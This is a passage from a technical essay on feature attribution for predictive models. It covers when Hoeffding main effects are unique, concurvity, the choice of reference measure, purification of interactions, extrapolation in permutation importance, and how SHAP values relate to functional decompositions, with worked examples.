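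Either feature alone reveals which square a point is in. Let s be +1 in the upper square and −1 in the lower one, and let u1 be the distance of X1 from the centre of its square. Then X1 = 1.5 + s + u1. If the model outputs X1, its main effects can be

(1 − c)·s + u1 for X1 and c·s for X2

for any number c. The features share nothing else, because a function of X1 can match a function of X2 within a square only if both are constant there. So u1 belongs to X1, and only s is free to move. At the input (2.9, 2.1) the output is 1.4 above average. Of this, 0.4 must go to X1, while the other 1 can go to either feature. Across all inputs, the part that can move accounts for 12/13 of the model's variance.

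A Gaussian pair with the same correlation of 12/13 has unique main effects, so the correlation coefficient alone does not determine whether main effects are unique. They can fail to be unique even when the correlation is zero. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, drew X1 from a standard Gaussian distribution and set X2 = |X1|. The two features are uncorrelated, but every function of X2 is also a function of X1. The researchers then trained an additive neural network, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results, to predict X2. The network split the effect between the two features, and the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

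### A missing combination can be harmless

In both examples, some combinations of feature values never occur. The duplicated bits are never (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the two squares leave two other squares empty. However, not every gap in the support destroys uniqueness.

Suppose one bit records that an applicant rents her home and another that she owns it. Neither may be true, but both never are. Let each bit equal 1 with probability 1/4. Ferrere and colleagues use a pair of this kind to illustrate a redundant set of building blocks. For each group of features they construct a function by multiplying signs, + for 0 and − for 1, and dividing by the probability of the values in question. With two bits this gives a constant and three other functions:

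| X1 | X2 | Probability | Function for X1 | Function for X2 | Function for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −4 | 4/3 | −4 |

Only three combinations occur, so three numbers define any function on the support, and four building blocks are one more than needed. Ferrere and colleagues therefore drop the interaction and call the result canonical "in the sense of simplicity".

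But the interaction column isn't a valid interaction, because its average is 2/2 − 4/4 − 4/4 = −1 and hierarchical orthogonality requires 0. If (1, 1) could occur, it would contribute +1 and bring the average to 0. The paper's general proof that these functions satisfy hierarchical orthogonality splits a sum over the support into separate sums for each feature, and that step requires every combination of feature values to be possible.

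Only the zero interaction satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. When X1 = 1, X2 must be 0, so an interaction that averages to zero given X1 = 1 must equal zero at (1, 0). By the same argument it is zero at (0, 1), and then it must also be zero at (0, 0). The main effects are unique too. If g(X1) = h(X2) on the support, then g(0) = h(0), g(0) = h(1) and g(1) = h(0), so all four values are equal. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore selects the decomposition with only main effects, without requiring a preference for simpler decompositions.

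For features with finitely many values, this reasoning gives a simple check for uniqueness. Linking each value of X1 to every value of X2 that occurs with it groups the values into connected clusters. A shared function must take the same value at both ends of a link, so it is constant on each cluster. The main effects are unique if there is only one cluster. Each additional cluster adds one number that the analyst is free to choose. The rent and ownership bits form one cluster, and the duplicated bits form two.

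Even when the effects are unique, they describe the model only on the support of the input distribution. For the two housing bits, OR, XOR and X1 + X2 have identical Hoeffding effects because they differ only for an applicant who both rents and owns, and that combination is outside the support.

### Three or more features

With three features, uniqueness can fail even when no two features share information. Let X2 and X3 be independent fair bits, and let X1 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Every pair of features is independent, so no pair shares a non-constant function. Yet a model that outputs X1 has two valid decompositions. One consists of a constant and a main effect of X1 equal to ±1/2. The other consists of the same constant and an interaction of X2 and X3 equal to ±1/2, which averages to zero given either bit.

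The total of the main effects is therefore no longer fixed, and it may not be the best additive approximation. In this example, the best additive approximation is the model itself, and the main effects in the second decomposition capture none of it. As the three-bit example in the previous section showed, the total can differ from the best additive approximation even when the Hoeffding effects are unique.

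Main effects can be ambiguous even when no two features carry the same information. If X3 = X1 + X2, then X1 + X2 − X3 is always zero, so adding a multiple of it to an additive model changes the main effects but not the predictions. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) states the general requirement for uniqueness in additive models as a "direct sum", meaning that centred functions of the separate features can add up to zero only if each of them is zero.

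### Sparse data and the order of the features

In real categorical datasets, most possible combinations of feature values never appear. Ferrere and colleagues give the example of a mushroom dataset whose 22 features allow about 10^14 combinations, of which 8,124 appear. Their decomposition has one building block for each possible combination, but only 8,124 of them can be linearly independent on the observed rows. Choosing which to keep is, in their words, "an ill-posed problem with a huge number of solutions". They attribute this problem to the geometry of the support, the set of combinations that occur, and expect it to affect any additive decomposition of sparse categorical data.

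The housing bits show that counting building blocks can overstate the problem, since a redundant set can coexist with unique Hoeffding effects. The count can also understate it. Suppose the reference measure consists of 1,000 rows with two independent continuous features. If no value occurs twice, each value of X1 identifies its row and so determines X2. There are then 1,000 clusters, and either feature alone can reproduce any model exactly on these rows. Pfeuffer and colleagues call the corresponding problem in model fitting empirical concurvity. It can arise for independent features whenever the curves are flexible enough to match each other on every training point. The main effects are meaningful only if the analyst groups the values or requires smooth curves.

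Ferrere and colleagues use a greedy rule to pick one decomposition. They list the building blocks in a fixed order, starting with the constant, then functions of X1, X2 and so on, then functions of pairs of features, then functions of larger groups. They go down the list and keep a function only if it is not a linear combination of those they have already kept. They stop once they have as many functions as there are distinct rows. Exactly one linear combination of the kept functions then reproduces the model.

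They tested this with five features. X1, X2 and X4 were independent and uniform on {0, 1, 2}, X3 was a copy of X2, and X5 was constant. The model was

sign(X1 − X2 + 0.5·X3)

The rule selected no function of X3 or X5. The main effect of X1 had a variance of 0.518, and the main effect of X2 and the interaction of X1 and X2 each had a variance of 0.074. X4, which the model ignores, got zero. Working through the nine combinations of X1 and X2 by hand gives the same values.

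X3 got nothing because it came after X2 in the list. If the order were reversed, X3 would get the 0.074 and X2 would get nothing. The main effect of X3 would then be +1/3, 0 and −1/3 at the values 0, 1 and 2, so the output would appear to fall as X3 rises. X3 has a positive coefficient in the formula, but the slope would be negative because it combines the effects of X2 and X3, which always move together, and X2 has the larger coefficient.

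With the duplicated bits, if the model outputs X2 and X1 comes first in the list, the rule gives all the credit to X1, even though the model does not depend on X1. This contradicts another remark by Ferrere and colleagues, that a feature gets zero coefficients if the model does not depend on it.

The order of a feature's categories can also matter. Suppose each side of the two squares is cut in half, so that each feature has categories a and b in the lower square and c and d in the upper one. The model outputs 1 if X2 is c, −1 if X2 is d, and 0 otherwise. If X1 is listed first, the greedy rule keeps all three functions of X1, but only the two functions of X2 that compare a with d and b with d. These functions can reproduce the model only if X1 has an effect of +1 in the upper square and −1 in the lower one, even though the model never uses X1. Listing category c first for X2 would remove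 this effect.

### Can simplicity decide?

Analysts have good reasons to prefer simple terms on sparse data. A single interaction of all the features could reproduce any model, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Ferrere and colleagues also argue that the omitted terms are not genuine interactions, because the kept terms fully determine them on the support. If a few main effects reproduce every prediction on the data, an analyst needs a reason to report anything more complicated.

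However, when X1 and X2 are copies, simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because their main effects are equally simple. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) makes this point about methods that select a small set of features. Such a method will keep one of two identical features, but either could be the "right" one.

Even when a preference for simple terms singles out one decomposition, that decomposition can be misleading. In the example where X1 records whether X2 and X3 differ, a simple-terms-first rule gives a main effect of X1, even if the model compares X2 with X3 and never uses X1. A more extreme example is a table whose first column is a customer number that differs in every row. Treated as a category, the customer number can reproduce every prediction, so the greedy rule would stop there and describe the whole model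 as a main effect of the customer number. This decomposition uses as few features as possible, but it is also as uninformative as any.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025), resolves ties differently, using the Elastic Net, which penalizes both the absolute size and the square of each coefficient. If two identical bits share an effect through coefficients of the same sign, the absolute part of the penalty is the same however they split it, but the squared part is smallest when they split it equally. So the penalty divides the credit equally between the two bits, while the greedy rule gives it all to whichever comes first. The paper says that no canonical choice is known and lists finding one as an open problem. Until one is found, it seems better to treat only the total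 credit as a finding, since the split depends on the convention used.

### When the overlap is almost complete

Features that nearly coincide are far more common than features that overlap exactly. Suppose two Gaussian features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The criterion holds, so every model with a decomposition has a unique one. All the credit goes to X1 when f = X1 and to X2 when f = X2. Switching between these models therefore moves all the credit to the other feature, even though it changes the output little. The mean squared difference between the models is 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.99 = 0.02, so they differ by only 0.14 in root mean square, while their outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

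Pfeuffer and colleagues prove how large this amplification can get. Suppose an additive model estimates the true effects of two inputs whose maximal correlation is ρ, and ignore any noise that no model could predict. Then the mean squared error in either effect is at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times the mean squared error of the predictions. The factor is about 1.6 when ρ = 0.6, 5.3 when ρ = 0.9 and 50 when ρ = 0.99. In the Gaussian example, mistaking X2 for X1 costs 0.02 in the predictions and 1 in each effect, which is almost exactly the worst case.

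This differs from the ambiguity of an exactly duplicated feature, where one model has many valid attributions and no input that can occur would help to decide among them. When the correlation is 0.99, there are two models, each with one attribution. Their predictions differ by more than 0.28 for about one input in twenty, where X1 and X2 are furthest apart, and the attributions correctly reflect that difference. It is uncertain which of the two models a training run will produce.

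Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) formalize that uncertainty as a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They want a ranking of features by overall importance to agree with the trained model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every pair of features. If one training run produces a model that relies more on X1 and another produces a model that relies more on X2, no ranking can have all three properties, since any fixed order contradicts one of the models. The proof is short because it starts from models that already disagree. It would hold even if every model had a unique attribution, and correlation matters only because it makes both kinds of model about equally good.

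Their evidence suggests that the premise is often true. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They explain that in boosted trees, where each tree is trained on the errors of the earlier ones, the feature chosen first uses up most of the signal it shares with the others. They predict that this feature will be used 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as a feature correlated with it, which is 5.3 times as often when the correlation ρ is 0.9. In their own simulations the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

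Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal attributions. The average is more reproducible, but it describes the training procedure rather than any single model. An applicant refused a loan by one model needs to know about that model, even if another training run would have produced a different explanation.

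### Concurvity in additive models

Statisticians call these problems concurvity in additive models, by analogy with collinearity in linear regression. They were writing about it by the 1980s. It has become more pressing with additive neural networks, because their flexible curves can approximate one another more easily than the smoother curves of older models.

The term "concurvity" often covers both exact and approximate overlap. Zhang and colleagues define it as a function of one feature being approximately equal to a sum of functions of the others, and say that it makes a model nonidentifiable. Strictly, moving an approximately shared function from one curve to another changes the predictions a little, so the components of a given model can remain unique. But the training data may not be enough to distinguish the original model from the altered one.

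For example, they simulated seven features and an outcome that depended directly on X1, X5 and X6, where X5 was the square of X3 plus a little noise. An additive network trained on X1, X5 and X6 had a test error of 0.528, and one trained on X1, X3 and X6 had 0.539, with standard deviations of about 0.01 over five runs. The two networks predicted almost equally well, but the first attributes to X5 what the second attributes to X3.

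*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports the more reassuring result that four ways of fitting an additive model to the same data produced closely matching curves. The paper infers that if two procedures disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. This is a useful test, except under concurvity. Two nearly identical features can each have plenty of data across their whole range even though very few points distinguish one from the other.

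Siems and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity during training by penalising correlation between the outputs of different curves. They tested this on data where X2 was irrelevant and the outcome equalled X1, with 40 random starting points for each setting. When X2 was an exact copy of X1, the penalised network used one feature or the other with "no natural preference". When the correlation was 0.9, it used X1 more often, because the data contained some evidence about which feature mattered.

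The penalty works well here because the true answer uses one feature. Suppose instead that the outcome is X1 + X2, for Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9. The true main effects are X1 and X2, which are strongly correlated, as hierarchical orthogonality allows. A heavily penalised network could output 1.9·X1 instead. It would fail to explain only 5% of the outcome's variance, but would attribute nothing to X2, which matters as much as X1.

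## The reference measure: why one model has different main effects for different populations

When a model's Hoeffding effects are unique, they are unique for a particular reference measure. Under another measure, the same model has a different set of effects, which is also unique. This happens even if the features are independent under both measures.

Suppose X1 records whether a patient takes a drug and X2 whether she carries a gene variant. A model outputs 1 if it predicts recovery and 0 if it does not. According to the model, the drug helps patients without the variant and harms patients with it, so the output is the XOR of the two bits: 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let the bits be independent, and let q be the share of patients who carry the variant. Among patients who take the drug, the model predicts recovery for the non-carriers, a share of 1 − q. Among the others it predicts recovery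 for the carriers, a share of q. Moving X1 from 0 to 1 therefore has a main effect of

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

This is +0.6 when q = 0.2, zero when q = 0.5 and −0.6 when q = 0.8. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore report opposite effects and both be correct. A hospital where 20% of patients carry the variant would report that the drug raises predicted recovery by 60 percentage points, while one where 80% carry it would report a fall of 60 points.

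Attributions can therefore change when the model does not. If a bank recalculates its model's main effects every year on the latest applicants, the effect of postcode may shrink or change sign without any retraining.

### What stays the same

The reference measure matters much less for additive models. Suppose f = c + g1(X1) + g2(X2) and every combination of feature values within their ranges can occur, so the support is a full rectangle. Then the main effects are g1 − E(g1) and g2 − E(g2) under any measure with this support, whether or not the features are correlated. Changing the measure changes only the averages, so each curve moves up or down without changing shape.

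The choice of reference population still affects the explanation an individual receives. If a model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, an applicant who earns $40,000 gets −10 points for income when the reference population averages $50,000, and +10 when it averages $30,000. The difference between two applicants' income attributions is the same with either population.

The full rectangle matters because additive models lose this protection when features share information. For example, on the two separate squares of the previous section, we can move part of X1's effect to X2 even though the model is additive.

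Otherwise the measure affects a feature's main effect through interactions. For the model β1·X1 + β2·X2 + β12·X1·X2 with independent features, the main effect of X1 has a slope of β1 + β12·E(X2). XOR is the case β1 = β2 = 1 and β12 = −2. More generally, under a product measure, the main effect of moving X1 from one value to another is the resulting change in output, averaged over X2. If the output rises at every value of X2, this effect is positive under every product measure, so an analyst can report its sign without choosing one.

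Whether a model has interactions also depends on the scale of its output. The product X1·X2 has an interaction, but its logarithm, log X1 + log X2, has none. Lengerich and colleagues tested mixtures of these two functions, using independent features between 0 and 1, and found that the interaction was zero for the pure logarithm and grew in proportion to the product's share. Many credit models add up contributions to the log-odds of repayment and then convert the total to a probability. The choice of measure changes such a model's main effects on the probability but not those on the log-odds.

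### How far apart the answers can be

Agrawal and Broderick (2021), in *The SKIM-FA Kernel*, prove that even the constant can differ by an arbitrarily large factor between a correlated distribution and the product measure with the same individual distributions. Their example is a weight-loss drug whose effect depends on exercise, X1, and protein consumption, X2, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected percentage decrease in body mass index is

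100·X1·X2 − 50

If the features are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the average decrease is 100 · 0.9 − 50 = 40. If they are independent, it is −50, so the drug appears to cause weight gain.

The main effects differ between the two measures as much as the constant does. Both main effects are zero under the product measure, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Under the correlated distribution, the main effects are about 50·(X1² − 1) for X1 and 50·(X2² − 1) for X2, and together they account for 99% of the variance.

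Agrawal and Broderick argue for the correlated distribution because the product measure gives too much weight to rare kinds of people, such as those who exercise a lot but eat little protein. The correlated distribution is the right choice for predicting what will happen once doctors prescribe the drug. But if researchers ran a trial that assigned exercise and diet at random, the product measure would describe the participants, and −50 would be the correct average.

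### The usual choices

The table below applies the common reference measures to the XOR model. Suppose 45% of patients neither take the drug nor carry the variant, 5% only carry the variant, 35% only take the drug, and 15% do both. So half of the patients take the drug, 20% carry the variant, and carriers are more likely than non-carriers to take the drug.

| Reference measure | Question it answers | Main effect of taking the drug |
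|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution of the data | How do predictions vary among actual patients? | +0.68 |
| Product of the individual distributions | How would they vary if drug use and the variant were unrelated? | +0.60 |
| Uniform grid | How do they vary if every combination counts equally? | 0 |
| A subpopulation where 80% carry the variant, independently of drug use | How do they vary within this group? | −0.60 |
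| Baseline: no drug, no variant | How does a patient differ from this reference patient? | +1 |
| Baseline: no drug, variant | How does a patient differ from this reference patient? | −1 |

A uniform grid depends on the range and scale chosen for each feature, so it isn't neutral. A uniform grid of incomes from zero to $1 million puts 80% of its weight above $200,000, and its points are unevenly spaced in the logarithm of income.

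People often want to know how they compare with a particular subpopulation. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan may care more about how she differs from approved applicants than from all applicants.

A single baseline gives the anchored decomposition, one member of the family that Kuo and colleagues describe. It uses the same inclusion-exclusion formula as Hoeffding's, but replaces each average with one evaluation of the model. For a baseline (b1, b2), the components are

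f0 = f(b1, b2)
f1(X1) = f(X1, b2) − f(b1, b2)
f12(X1, X2) = f(X1, X2) − f(X1, b2) − f(b1, X2) + f(b1, b2)

and f2 has the same form as f1. Each component is zero whenever one of its features equals its baseline value, and this condition makes the decomposition unique. It requires no data and no estimate of a distribution, but everything depends on one point. As the table shows, the choice of reference patient can reverse the drug's effect.

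Both the baseline and the uniform grid have counterparts in regression with categorical features. Dummy coding, which compares each category with a reference category, corresponds to an anchored decomposition. Effect coding compares each category with an unweighted average of all categories, and Lengerich and colleagues note that it matches the functional ANOVA with uniform weights.

The average input can seem like a compromise between a single-point baseline and a distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it gives the same components as averaging over the data when the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature separately. Both conditions hold in the XOR example, where the model equals X1 + X2 − 2·X1·X2 and is therefore linear in each feature. With q = 0.2, the baseline patient has a gene variant value of 0.2, and the main effect is again 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6.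 For a strongly curved model, however, the output at the average input can be far from the average output.

Fumagalli and colleagues also describe a "marginal" decomposition that mixes two measures. Its constant is the average over the actual, correlated data, but its main effects average over one feature regardless of the other's value. In the weight-loss example, the constant is 40 and each feature has a main effect of −90, whatever the person's exercise or diet. These effects come entirely from the mismatch between the two measures.

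*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the references that attribution methods use, including zero, the population mean and random training examples. It concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that researchers should report the reference with the result.

### Purification: moving main effects out of interactions

Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm, which they call purification, makes the role of the measure easy to see. It applies to models that are constant within bins, such as decision trees, so that one can write each component as a table of numbers. It works as follows:

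1. Take an interaction table and compute the weighted average of each row.
2. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other feature.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages to zero, then move the averages of the main effects into the constant.

The procedure starts with the largest interactions, moving averages from three-way tables into two-way tables before moving averages from two-way tables into main effects. Each step adds to one table what it subtracts from another, so the predictions never change. The reference measure affects the procedure only by setting the weights in the averages.

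For the AND of two fair bits with a correlation of 0.6, these steps reproduce the alternating calculation that gave main effects of ±0.25 in the section on hierarchical orthogonality. Balancing the columns unbalances the rows again, and each step leaves 60% of the previous imbalance. With equal weights, the rows would stay balanced and one pass would be enough.

Lengerich and colleagues also state a theorem that the amount left to move at least halves with each step, whatever the weights, but this cannot be right for strongly correlated features. If the two bits have a correlation of 0.95, the procedure still converges, but each step leaves 95% of the imbalance, so shrinking it a thousandfold takes about 135 steps. In their experiments almost all of the movement happened in the first pass, but they drew the weight of each cell at random, which creates little dependence between features.

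They tried three kinds of weights: uniform, the observed frequency of each cell, and a "Laplace" mixture of the two. They regard the true data distribution as the correct choice, but note that it is seldom known. Because the Laplace weights give every cell some weight, they also make the effects of duplicated bits unique. If the model uses only X1, the entire effect is assigned to X1. This assignment depends on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur in the data.

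One of the models that Lengerich and colleagues trained on real data predicts house prices in California. Its original interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The purified interaction did not, and the researchers traced the error to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

In models of COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, boosted trees with a single split often gave main effects with the opposite sign to those of purified two-split trees. The choice of weights also greatly changed the size of the purified effects. The paper reports in one place that the choice of weights occasionally changed their signs, and in another that it did not.

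A third dataset recorded deaths in intensive care. The effect of age barely changed in a model that fits main effects before interactions. The effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions, changed a lot even in that model. The purified curves for different weights suggested different risks when blood urea nitrogen was near 50.

The clearest numbers come from Lengerich and colleagues' reanalysis of a simulation study by Wright, Ziegler and König (2016). That study used five formulas to test whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants, and it reached a pessimistic conclusion. For each formula, the table gives a coefficient for each variant and one for their product. The other columns give the two variants' main effects after purification with uniform weights, under which half of the people carry each variant. The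 last column instead applies β1 + β12·E(X2) to independent variants that 10% of people carry.

| Formula | Original coefficients | Main effects, uniform weights | Main effects, 10% carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Modifier | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.1, 1.1 |
| No interaction | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Redundant | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Synergistic | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.1, 1.1 |

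The "interaction only" formula also has main effects, and the purified interactions are equally strong in all the formulas that have one. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that forests find interactions, but more readily when the same variants also have strong main effects. Their comparison depends on the reference measure. They report that the main effects of the synergistic formula are three times as strong as those of the interaction-only formula, but with 10% carriers they are eleven times as strong. Only the formula without an interaction has the same main effects in both columns.

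Later work by Agrawal and Broderick makes the dependence on the measure more explicit. They first fit a model as if the features were independent, because this is much faster, and then convert its effects to those for the actual distribution. For models with pairwise interactions, their formula subtracts a constant and a function of each of its features from every interaction, and adds them to the overall constant and the main effects, much as purification does.

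Ferrere and colleagues give a formula for continuous features that lie in a box and have a density between two positive constants. For each group of features, they multiply polynomials that each average to zero on a uniform grid, divide the products by the group's joint density, and build the group's component from the resulting terms. In any average over the data, the density cancels and the polynomials average to zero. Dividing by the density also makes these terms largest where data are scarcest, so errors in the estimated density have the most effect there.

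### The case against weighting inputs that never occur

Giles Hooker used the actual distribution in his 2007 decomposition to avoid extrapolation, which means relying on a model's outputs far from its training data. A product measure can require a lot of extrapolation. In the two-squares example, it would put half its weight on the two squares that contain no data.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) studies the problem through permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error grows. Shuffling breaks the link between that feature and the others. For example, shuffling the sex column in data with equal numbers of men and women tests the model on pregnant men about as often as on pregnant women.

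In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. X1 to X5 all had a coefficient of 1, and X9 had 1.2. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked them correctly. When X1 and X2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, because a fitted line continues in the same direction where there are no data. In a variant where X1 and X2 should have ranked just below X3, X4 and X5, more data reduced the error at high correlations, but some remained even with 5,000 observations.

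A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome was X1 plus noise, and X2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with X1. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended only on X1. In the empty corner where X1 was high and X2 was low, each tree had to base its prediction on points from one end of the data. Some trees used points with a similar X1 and others used points with a similar X2, so the average prediction depended on both. Permutation importance evaluates the forest in such corners and therefore attributes an effect to X2. Neural networks also fail in these corners, but by giving widely different predictions when trained on equivalent data.

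An earlier paper by Hooker and Mentch, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), gives a real but less conclusive example. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but so could redundancy, since a new forest can get much of the information temperature would have provided from other features.

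The errors can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data, where prices have a variance of 84. Permutation importance for ZN, the residential zoning feature, was about 220, but it fell to 0.72 when they kept the shuffled values compatible with the other features. One house with a predicted price of 6.0 had a SHAP value of 448 for its tax rate, because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000.

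This regression explained 92% of the variance in the test data, more than the neural network or the random forest. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model extrapolates well, since test data come from the same places as training data. The random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict a price of −1,000.

Mase, Owen and Seiler take the strongest position in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, arguing that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on unlikely or impossible inputs. They propose a method that uses only observed data. *TRIP* (2025) presents a less drastic approach, a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation importance unreliable.

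### When rare inputs are the point

Hooker and colleagues limit their criticism to importance as an estimate of how the outcome depends on the features in the world. They set aside the "model audit", which takes a trained model as fixed and describes its behaviour. The forest's output does depend on X2 in the empty corners, so reporting that dependence describes the forest correctly, even though it would be wrong as a claim about the world.

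An auditor may need that description. If a lender's model uses a protected characteristic that other features predict almost perfectly, a restricted importance measure, which accounts for the correlation, will be close to zero for that characteristic because it adds almost no information beyond the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the unrestricted measure, by contrast, is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. In their figures for Hooker's ten-feature formula, the restricted importance of X1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation between X1 and X2 rises to 0.9, although the coefficient of X1 is still 1. X1 then ranks below X7, which has a coefficient of 0.5 and an importance of 0.044.

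Models also score real people whose inputs are rare, such as an applicant with a low income and an expensive address. An average weighted by frequency is little help in understanding how the model scores her. People may also use the model on a new population, where combinations that were rare in training are common. Its weak performance on those combinations is then a reason to examine its predictions for them before anyone relies on it.

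None of this justifies giving weight to impossible combinations, such as pregnant men. Nobody will ask for a prediction about a pregnant man, so the model's output there has no consequences, but under a product measure it can dominate the reported effect. An auditor could instead choose a measure that gives extra weight to rare combinations and none to impossible ones. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the subject as well as data, because a combination missing from the data may be impossible or may not have come up yet.

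## SHAP values and Hoeffding effects: equal under independence, different under correlation

The Hoeffding decomposition of a model with twenty features has about a million components, but people who ask for an explanation usually want one number per feature. Producing those numbers requires dividing every interaction among its features, and SHAP does this with a rule from game theory. If the features are independent, the rule divides each Hoeffding component equally among the features it involves. If they are correlated, the rule divides other quantities, which differ between versions of SHAP.

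### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, based on what every smaller group could earn on its own. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to predictive models in 2017 and called the method SHAP. The features are the members, and the total to divide is the model's output for one input minus its average output.

The method needs a value function v, which gives the expected output when only some of the input's features are known. It equals the model's output when all of them are known and the average output when none are.

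The loan applicant introduced at the start had an estimate of 62%, against an average of 80%. Suppose the expected estimate is 66% for someone who knows only her income and 70% for someone who knows only her postcode. If we learn her income first, it lowers the estimate by 14 points, and her postcode then lowers it by 4. If we learn her postcode first, it lowers the estimate by 10 points, and her income then lowers it by 8. The Shapley value averages each feature's changes over the two orders, which gives −11 points for income and −7 for postcode.

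With d features there are d! orders, and the attribution to feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S that do not contain i

The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, describe them as follows:

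- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two features with identical contributions get equal attributions.
- Dummy player: a feature that contributes nothing gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Biccari and colleagues also prove that the axioms require a separate attribution for each output when a model has several. In all four axioms, a feature's "contribution" means the change in v when we add the feature to a subset. The model itself does not appear in the axioms.

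### Dividends

Another game theorist, John Harsanyi, described the same division in a way that makes the link to Hoeffding's components visible. The dividend of a subset is the part of its value that its smaller subsets do not already account for:

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

In the loan example, income has a dividend of −14 and postcode has a dividend of −10. Together they change the estimate by −18, so the pair has a dividend of +6.

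Dividends also give a short proof that the axioms allow only one division. Every value function is a sum of simple ones, each of which pays a single dividend w(A) as soon as all the features in A are known. In such a game, the features outside A contribute nothing and get zero. The features in A are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and efficiency makes each amount w(A)/|A|. Adding up the simple games gives

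φ_i = Σ w(A) / |A|, summed over all subsets A that contain i

For the applicant, this is −14 + 3 = −11 for income and −10 + 3 = −7 for postcode, as before.

The pair's dividend of +6 could have two causes. The model might subtract less for a low income when the postcode is poor, which would be an interaction. Or it might just add separate penalties for income and postcode. Since her postcode partly reveals her income, each feature alone would then already lower the estimate to reflect both penalties, and the pair's dividend would correct the double counting. The dividend is the same in both cases, but the second can't occur if the features are independent.

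### Independent features

If v(S) is the conditional expectation E(f | X_S), the formula for the dividends is the same as Hoeffding's inclusion-exclusion formula. For independent features, the dividends are therefore the Hoeffding components evaluated at the input. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the result for three features:

φ1 = f1 + (f12 + f13)/2 + f123/3

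Each feature gets all of its main effect, half of every pairwise interaction it is part of and a third of the three-way interaction. For the AND of two independent fair bits, the input (1, 1) has main effects of 1/4 and an interaction of 1/4, so each bit gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. At (1, 0), X1 gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 and X2 gets −1/4 − 1/8 = −3/8.

Art Owen showed in 2014 that the same rule can divide variance instead of a single prediction. Each component of AND has a variance of 1/16, so each bit gets 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, or half of the total. That share lies between the bit's lower Sobol′ index of one third and its upper index of two thirds.

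The equal split also simplifies computation. A feature contributes its main effect if it joins first, and its main effect plus all its interactions if it joins last. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, the Shapley value is exactly the average of these two contributions. For twenty features, this requires evaluating v on 42 subsets instead of 1,048,576. Herren and colleagues show that the standard SHAP software evaluates these subsets first, so it works well for models dominated by simple interactions.

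But the split discards information. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can get an attribution of zero even though it appears in several components, because the components can cancel. Consider the model X1 + X1·X2 for independent features with mean 0. At the input (1, −2), X1 has a main effect of 1 and half of the interaction is −1, so X1 gets zero. Yet when X2 = −2, the output is −X1, so raising X1 by 1 lowers the output by 1.

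Bordt and von Luxburg address this by reporting interactions separately up to a chosen size n. Their "n-Shapley values" range from ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 to the full decomposition at n = d.

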